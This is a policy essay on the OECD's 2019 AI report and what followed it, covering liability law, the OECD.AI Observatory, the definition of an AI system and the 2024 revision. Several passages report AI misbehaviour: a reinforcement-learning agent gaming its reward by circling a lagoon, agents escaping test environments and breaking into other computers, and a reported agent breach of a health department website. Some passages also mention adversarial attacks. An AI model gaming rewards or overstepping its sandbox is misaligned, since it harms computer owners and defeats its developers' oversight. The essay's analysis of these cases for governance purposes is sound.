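A theoretical guarantee is a proof that certain outcomes cannot happen. People trust encryption because of such proofs, and a designer could build a vote-counting system that provably follows the agreed procedure. This approach requires stating both the problem and the solution in exact mathematical terms, which is impossible in most real settings. Even in the game of Go, the OECD's example, a programmer can guarantee that the software makes only legal moves, but not that a neural network will choose good ones.

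Statistical evidence measures how well a system performs overall. It can show, for example, that an automatic landing system has fewer accidents than human pilots, or that a lender's software approves more men than women in similar circumstances. Relying on such evidence protects trade secrets and can reveal small harms visible only in aggregate. It works badly if nobody can say in advance what to measure, or if waiting for failures is unacceptable. It also cannot show whether a particular decision was wrong.

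Explanation suits disputes over fault and problems that nobody has fully specified. An explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a given factor would have changed the result, and why two similar cases came out differently. An investigator can answer these without examining the inside of the network. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, the investigator can resubmit a loan application with only the applicant's race changed and see whether the decision changes. This is harder with images, because the investigator would need a second face that is identical except for, say, gender.

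The original summary table by Doshi-Velez and colleagues lists explanation as poorly suited to situations in which other forms of accountability are *not* possible. The OECD's adapted table omits the "not". Doshi-Velez and colleagues must have meant the version without it, since an explanation that takes a lot of effort is least worthwhile where an easier check would do.

The OECD opposes requiring explanations everywhere, mainly because of the cost. Developers usually have to plan for explanations from the start, which is a particular burden for small firms. For example, if the data for a heart-disease detector did not include patients' gender, nobody can later check how gender affected a diagnosis, even though the system may have inferred it from other conditions. Requiring explanations can also reduce accuracy, because a model simple enough to understand may leave out useful variables.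 The OECD would accept an opaque model for climate prediction, but suggests that predicting reoffending may call for a simple one.

This is reasonable, although the trade-off does not always exist. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, whom the OECD cites, found that a simple model with two variables predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. An explainable model would have lost almost no accuracy in that case, so a regulator should ask for evidence of a loss before accepting it as an excuse.

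The OECD also mentions "optimisation transparency", an idea from David Weinberger, one of the Harvard group. Developers would state what a system is optimised to do, and the public would judge it by its results rather than its inner workings.

### Accountability in proportion to the stakes

Accountability, in the OECD's usage, means placing the onus for a system's proper functioning on the right organisation or person. Somebody must be able to find out who is responsible for a decision, correct it before anyone acts on it, and challenge it afterwards. The nearest thing in the chapter to a working procedure is a cycle of six risk-management steps, which AI actors repeat across the AI system lifecycle:

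1. Define the system's objectives, functions and properties in context.
2. Identify the people and organisations that are involved or affected.
3. Assess the possible benefits and risks for each of them.
4. Choose safeguards that are in proportion to the risk.
5. Put the safeguards in place.
6. Monitor the results and feed them back into the earlier steps.

A company that sorts job applications with AI might find at step 3 that the software marks down people with career breaks. It could respond at step 4 by having a recruiter read those applications, then check at step 6 whether more of these applicants reach an interview. Written records of these choices help outsiders see who decided what. But the steps don't set a standard. The company may weigh its own "goals and objectives" when it picks safeguards, and the OECD doesn't say how much risk should stop a project or who should check the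 company's judgment.

The OECD says that safeguards should match the stakes. A machine can recommend a restaurant by itself, but a judge should treat a risk score as one factor among others, and the defendant should be able to appeal. According to the OECD, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a human "in the loop" for any decision with a significant impact on people's lives. That overstates the law, which allows fully automated decisions under some contracts, with explicit consent, or where legislation authorises them.

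Assessing each use of AI separately can miss harm that accumulates across uses. The OECD imagines lenders, insurers and employers all relying on the same few AI tools. An error in one tool could lead to the same person being refused a loan, an insurance policy and a job. Each refusal might look minor to the company responsible. A small error that affects a million people can also do more damage than a large one that affects ten. The OECD therefore wants policy makers to consider total harm as well as immediate risk. This is one of the chapter's best points, but the six steps do not put it into practice, because each organisation assesses only its own system.

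### Safety as product safety and digital security

The OECD calls an AI system safe if it does not pose "unreasonable safety risks" in normal or foreseeable use or misuse throughout its lifecycle. This definition of safety uses the language of consumer products. A carmaker, for example, has to allow for drivers who stop paying attention, since that misuse is foreseeable, but does not have to remove every risk. Robustness is the ability to withstand adverse conditions, including attacks.

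The report also covers digital security, because hackers could take over a driverless car or a home appliance and because machine learning has weaknesses of its own. Attackers can tamper with the training data or design an "adversarial example", an input that causes a confident mistake. In the best-known case, researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for people to notice, and a network classified it as a gibbon with close to 100% confidence. A sticker on a stop sign might make a car read it as a "yield" sign.

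The OECD poses four questions for lawmakers. How can they ensure that products stay safe, including those that keep learning after they are sold? Who should be liable for harm, and to what extent? Should liability be strict or depend on fault, and what role should insurance play? And how can courts enforce the law, which involves deciding what counts as a "defect", who must prove it and what remedies apply?

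In 2019 the European Commission was reviewing the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, which makes producers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not negligent. The Commission's preliminary view was that this model was broadly appropriate, but that AI made terms such as "product" and "defect" harder to apply. The EU has since replaced the 1985 law with the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive (EU) 2024/2853. The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 law still governs earlier ones.

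The new directive keeps strict liability and treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when judging whether it is defective. Manufacturers also remain liable for faulty updates, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety, as long as these are within their control.

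The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the European Union has made this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. Another rule deals with the black-box problem. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it, though the company can try to rebut the presumption.

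Companies can escape liability under the law by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may help the makers of systems nobody fully understands, though member states can restrict it. The law covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves trigger liability. Someone wrongly refused credit because of a biased score would have to rely on other laws.

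### What the report leaves out

The OECD confines its discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could generalise across cognitive functions as people do, to one box in chapter 1. It writes that views on AGI "vary widely", but that experts agree it would greatly amplify the effects of AI and might arrive "sometime during the 21st century". The chapter focuses on uses that already exist or are foreseeable in the short and medium term.

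There was a good case for focusing on existing uses of AI. Governments in 2019 already had to deal with credit scores, sentencing tools and driverless-car trials, and had evidence about how they worked. Dozens of governments could agree on principles for these without first agreeing on whether AGI was possible. The report is also still relevant, since the EU's new directive answers questions from chapter 4 almost one by one.

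The problem of systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend was not confined to AGI, so a focus on the near term doesn't justify leaving it out. Chapter 1 describes reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adapts to rewards. If the reward is an imperfect measure of what the developers want, the program can learn to collect it without doing the job. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game but learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over for points, and never finished the race. In their opening paragraph, Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others on accidents of this kind. The OECD borrowed Doshi-Velez and colleagues' three approaches, but its reference list for chapter 4 does not include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

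The OECD notes that some systems "may even change their own behaviour in unforeseen ways", and it asks operators to monitor unintended effects. But its definition of an AI system assumes "human-defined objectives", and its list of research on safety and reliability has three entries: adversarial examples, verification and other attacks. The OECD presents danger as coming from a defect, a careless user or a malicious outsider.

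This account does not fit AI agents well. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that by October 2026, incidents involving agents had intensified the European debate over who is responsible when AI systems cause harm, including during testing before release. An agent that escaped its test environment and broke into other computers might do so only to finish its assigned task, so the break-in would not prove that it had lasting aims of its own. But its developers would not have wanted the break-in, and the intruder would be the AI system itself.

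Some of the report's tools still apply to AI agents. Its definition of safety covers the whole lifecycle, including testing, and the six steps are still useful if developers assess the risks before the first test and include the owners of any computer an agent might reach. Ordinary digital security matters even more than before. So does the advice of Doshi-Velez and colleagues to store data from each decision, since investigators need a record of each step an agent took.

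Other tools need changing. The OECD judges the stakes by what people use a system for, but the same general-purpose agent can do harmless office work or break into a network, so safeguards have to depend on what it is able to do. Statistical evidence helps only if the system behaves in tests as it will in use. Optimisation transparency fails because a developer can honestly declare what it trained a system to do and be wrong about what the system learned. Proofs about the agent itself are not feasible, but engineers may be able to prove things about parts of the environment that contains it.

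Liability is the weakest fit because the new directive exempts developers that have neither put a product on the market nor put it into service, which probably rules out most claims over testing before release. The European Union also allows only individuals to claim compensation, so a company could not claim for servers that an agent had damaged. A separate proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier, but the Commission withdrew it. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were split over whether to bring AI liability rules back, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

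## What did the OECD build on the report?

Chapter 5 of the report, *AI policies and initiatives*, lists what governments and other organisations were doing about AI in early 2019. It covers 26 countries, from Argentina to the United States, as well as international bodies, engineering associations, companies, civil society groups and trade unions. The OECD says it did not assess whether any of the national plans were working, but it found that most of them aimed at productivity and competitiveness. It sorted their contents using a framework from the business scholar Michael Porter, who traced a country's advantage in an industry to its skills and resources, demand at home, supporting industries, and the strategies and rivalry of its firms.

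The entry on Canada is mostly about funding, including the CAD 125 million the government put into a five-year strategy in 2017 to train researchers and connect institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. The entry on Germany includes 15 rules that a government ethics commission wrote for self-driving cars. According to the OECD, under these rules a car that has to hit someone should hit whoever would be hurt less, regardless of age, race or gender. The commission was more cautious. It forbade choosing victims by personal characteristics, but it also wrote that no program could settle a choice between one life and another beyond ethical dispute. UNI Global Union, which represents more than 20 million workers in skills and services, wanted two measures that are not in the OECD Principles: an "ethical black box" in AI systems to record data about their ethical settings, and a ban on lethal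 autonomous weapons.

Chapter 5 also shows that the OECD knew of the safety research it left out of chapter 4. Its table of guidelines includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper on accidents. The chapter reprints the headings of the Asilomar AI Principles from a 2017 conference, including "capability caution" and "recursive self-improvement". It describes OpenAI as a non-profit with 60 full-time researchers and a mission to build safe AGI. But it presents these only as other people's concerns and doesn't take up any of them.

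Parts of the inventory in chapter 5 were out of date before the report came out in June 2019. The chapter still described an Estonian pilot project as planned for 2018 and a presentation of EU ethics guidelines as due on 9 April 2019. It counted Finland among the countries developing a strategy, then described the strategy Finland had published in October 2017. The inventory also included the "International Panel on AI" that Canada and France announced in 2018, which became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 and joined forces with the OECD's own AI programme in 2024.

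### From a chapter to a database

The OECD had been planning an online observatory since 2018, alongside the report and the Principles, and in chapter 5 of the report it promised to launch one in 2019. The OECD.AI Policy Observatory opened on 27 February 2020, according to the OECD's *A platform to share and shape AI policies*. The launch took place at the first meeting of the OECD's new network of AI experts.

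Under the Recommendation, CDEP must provide a forum for exchanging information on AI policy, develop measurement and practical guidance, monitor how governments implement the Recommendation, and report to the Council within five years. The OECD chose to do most of this through the Observatory, which the Recommendation does not mention. In VentureBeat's *OECD on AI Policy Observatory launch*, Audrey Plonk, then the OECD's new head of digital economy policy, said of the Principles, "We could just put them on the shelf and walk away." The OECD instead wanted a platform that would get governments talking about how to carry them out.

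| Part of the Observatory | Contents in 2026 | Counterpart in the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy Navigator | Over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations | Chapter 5 |
| Live data | Investment, research, jobs, software, AI models, computing power | Chapter 2, for investment |
| Incidents and Hazards Monitor | About 19,660 events | None |
| Catalogue of tools and metrics | Technical, procedural and educational tools | Chapter 4, loosely |
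| OECD.AI Index | 28 indicators for OECD members | None |

The Policy Navigator is the direct successor to chapter 5. Governments and international organisations each have a contact point who submits entries, and OECD analysts add and edit others (OECD, 2025). Each entry shows when it was last updated. The Navigator replaced an earlier database that the European Commission helped to develop, which held over 600 initiatives from more than 60 countries, according to slides by Perset, one of the report's authors. The Navigator is about twice as large, though some of the growth must come from wider coverage and not from governments doing more.

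The Navigator relies on governments to describe their own work, so its quality depends on what they submit. When the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, counted the entries for its table *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, it left out blank records and duplicates, such as a second copy of Argentina's national AI plan. Susan Ariel Aaronson's 2023 CIGI paper on the same data was more critical of the governments than of the OECD. Aaronson found that governments had evaluated fewer than 1% of the programmes they listed, and that their entries did not always match their own websites. The Navigator fixed chapter 5's problem with dates, but it still has the chapter's more serious problem, which is that it contains almost no information about whether the policies work.

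The live data extend chapter 2. The OECD now takes investment figures from Preqin, research data from OpenAlex and Scopus, jobs and skills data from LinkedIn, and software data from GitHub. It also tracks computing power, which the report did not identify as a source of market power. The LinkedIn and GitHub data cover only people who use those services, so differences between countries partly reflect how popular the services are in each one.

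### Counting incidents and collecting tools

In the report, the OECD had only scattered examples of AI going wrong. It now defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how software finds both in the news:

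1. A news service, Event Registry, groups articles about the same happening into events. The monitor retrieves the ones with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model filters out events that seem irrelevant. A larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label.
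4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm.
5. The software compares the summary with existing entries, and a model decides whether to merge them.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. The OECD had reported about 18,935 in mid-November, an increase of roughly 30 entries a day.

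The raw total includes warnings and duplicates as well as accidents. The hazards from 5 December include a speech in which the head of MI6 warned about AI, and a similar warning from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Two entries from 4 December cover the same fall in the price of bitcoin, and step 5 should have merged them. The OECD acknowledges that the media report only some of what happens, and it points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage, which is a better use of the data than the raw total.

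The monitor is more useful for finding cases. One entry from November describes an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian health department website in June, after which the prime minister announced an AI safety regulator. Chapter 4 covered defective products and malicious outsiders but had no category for this kind of event.

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is the weakest part of the Observatory. Anyone can submit a tool, and software also collects popular projects from GitHub and uses ChatGPT to label them. Some recent entries are clearly relevant, such as a framework for "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). But the catalogue also lists Amazon's software for detecting anomalies in water use and one of Amazon's language models, and it's hard to see how these products help anyone else make AI trustworthy. The OECD writes that its staff vet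 submissions for accuracy, but it also writes in a disclaimer on the same page that neither it nor its members vet or endorse the tools, so it's safer to assume that a listed tool hasn't been vetted.

### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD published the technical paper on its AI Index on 19 February 2026 (OECD, 2026). The Index has five components, one for each of the Principles' recommendations to governments, including the one on international co-operation, which chapter 4 of the 2019 report does not cover. Each component has sub-components, each with one or more of the Index's 28 indicators.

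To turn these into scores, the OECD first makes the data from different sources comparable and estimates missing values. It then converts the indicators to a common scale, weights them and combines them. The weights matter a great deal, because a country that publishes a lot of AI research but trains few workers will look strong or weak depending on how much research and training each count.

An expert group met eight times over two years to work on the Index. The OECD had meant the Index to inform the 2024 review of the Principles, but it was well over a year too late. So far it covers only OECD members, which leaves out adherents such as Argentina and Brazil.

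In the technical paper, the OECD describes the Index as a way to assess how countries implement the Recommendation. It is more careful on the Observatory, where it says the Index is not a ranking or "an absolute measure of implementation" and warns users to be cautious when comparing years, since the indicators may change. This caution is justified because a country can have a strong AI sector for reasons unrelated to the Recommendation. And because the Index follows the five recommendations to governments, a high score is not evidence that a country's AI systems are fair, transparent or safe, as the five values call for.

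### The definition and its spread

The OECD's one-sentence definition of an AI system may be its most influential text on AI. The OECD Council replaced the 2019 version on 8 November 2023.

| 2019 | November 2023 | The OECD's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Developers do not program every objective directly |
| No mention of input or inference | The system infers from its input how to generate outputs | Input matters, and people or machines can provide it |
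| Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | To make clear that generative AI is included |
| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too |
| Autonomy varies | Autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment vary | Some systems keep changing in use |

The most fundamental change was to drop "human-defined" from the description of an AI system's objectives. The OECD explained it in an article co-written by Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that AIGO had started from. A self-driving car, for example, may have instructions to obey traffic rules but no statement of their purpose, which is to protect lives. ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. The OECD's explanatory memorandum of March 2024 adds the example of recommender systems that learn what users like during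 use, so nobody fully knows the objective in advance. Under the 2019 wording, a company could have argued that a system with objectives nobody had defined wasn't an AI system. The new definition allows for the possibility that a system learns the wrong objective, though it does nothing to prevent it.

Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the new definition was likely to go into the AI Act, which the European Union was negotiating at the time. The final Act used it almost word for word. The Act states that an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness", so software that stays fixed after release still counts. Its preamble excludes programs that only execute rules people wrote. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI uses nearly the same definition. The definition creates no legal duties in the Recommendation, but in the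 AI Act it determines whether a company has to comply with a law backed by fines.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, traced this family of definitions through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and a search of the academic literature. They found that most regulatory and standards definitions go back to a few sources, above all Russell and Norvig's textbook and AIGO's *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*. They give the OECD some credit for making definitions more alike across countries, but argue that its successive frameworks further blurred the already unclear boundary between an AI *model* and an AI *system*. They counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models, many of which just describe a model as part of a system.

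The EU's AI Act gives different duties to those who provide a model, those who provide a system and those who deploy one, so the boundary between model and system has practical consequences. Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A bank might take a general-purpose language model, write hidden instructions for it, add a filter and retrain it slightly on its own records. Under these definitions, the instructions and the filter change only the system, while retraining that alters the parameters changes the model.

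They also apply the distinction to real disputes. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the makers of the underlying model, because components the developers had added led the model to produce it. When Italy's privacy regulator banned ChatGPT in 2023, it restricted the service, but the personal data it objected to may already have been embedded in the model. The proposed definition would help to label the parts in cases like these, but it doesn't settle who should be liable. It is also narrower than AIGO's description, because it is designed for neural networks and AIGO's also covered hand-written rules.

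### The 2024 revision

In May 2024 the OECD's ministers revised the Principles. The most important change on safety is a new clause under which people should be able to override, repair or safely take out of service an AI system that risks causing undue harm or "exhibits undesired behaviour". The clause replaced passages on traceability and risk management in the 2019 principle on robustness, security and safety. The ministers expanded those passages and moved them to the principle on accountability.

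"Undesired behaviour" is broad enough to include a system pursuing something its developers never intended, a possibility the report had hardly considered. But under the clause, such mechanisms should be in place only "as appropriate". It doesn't specify who must be able to stop a system, how quickly, or how they would show in advance that the mechanism works. Stopping an agent that has already broken into somebody else's computers is a different problem from turning off a credit-scoring system.

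The other changes respond mostly to generative AI and to the growing number of national rules. The revised text covers misinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability, and is more specific about what AI actors should disclose. It also recommends that governments make their rules work together, a goal now included in the heading of the third recommendation to governments, "enabling interoperable governance and policy environment". Ministers again asked for practical guidance, according to the OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI. The results include that guidance and an AI Policy Toolkit that helps governments search for examples of policies to adapt, described in Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*.

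### How much influence?

More than 50 countries have endorsed the Principles, by the OECD's count, up from 42 in May 2019. Adherence is voluntary, so the number is evidence of little more than political acceptance. The OECD's 2024 review for the Council concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation and found it a useful reference, but the OECD was assessing its own standard and relied heavily on what governments reported.

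It's also difficult to know what governments would have done without the Recommendation. Chapter 5 provides a baseline. By the time the Council adopted the Recommendation, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States already had AI strategies, and many other governments were writing one. They were funding research, training specialists and opening up data before the OECD recommended any of it. The OECD still publishes reviews of national policies, such as *An Overview of National AI Strategies and Policies* (2021), but a match between a policy and a principle is weak evidence that the principle caused the policy.

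The definition is much better evidence, since nobody would arrive at the same unusual sentence independently. But it reached lawmakers through AIGO and the Recommendation, so they didn't need to read the report. The people who revised the definition in 2023 added inference, which the Council had left out in 2019, but they could have taken it from AIGO's paper as easily as from the report.
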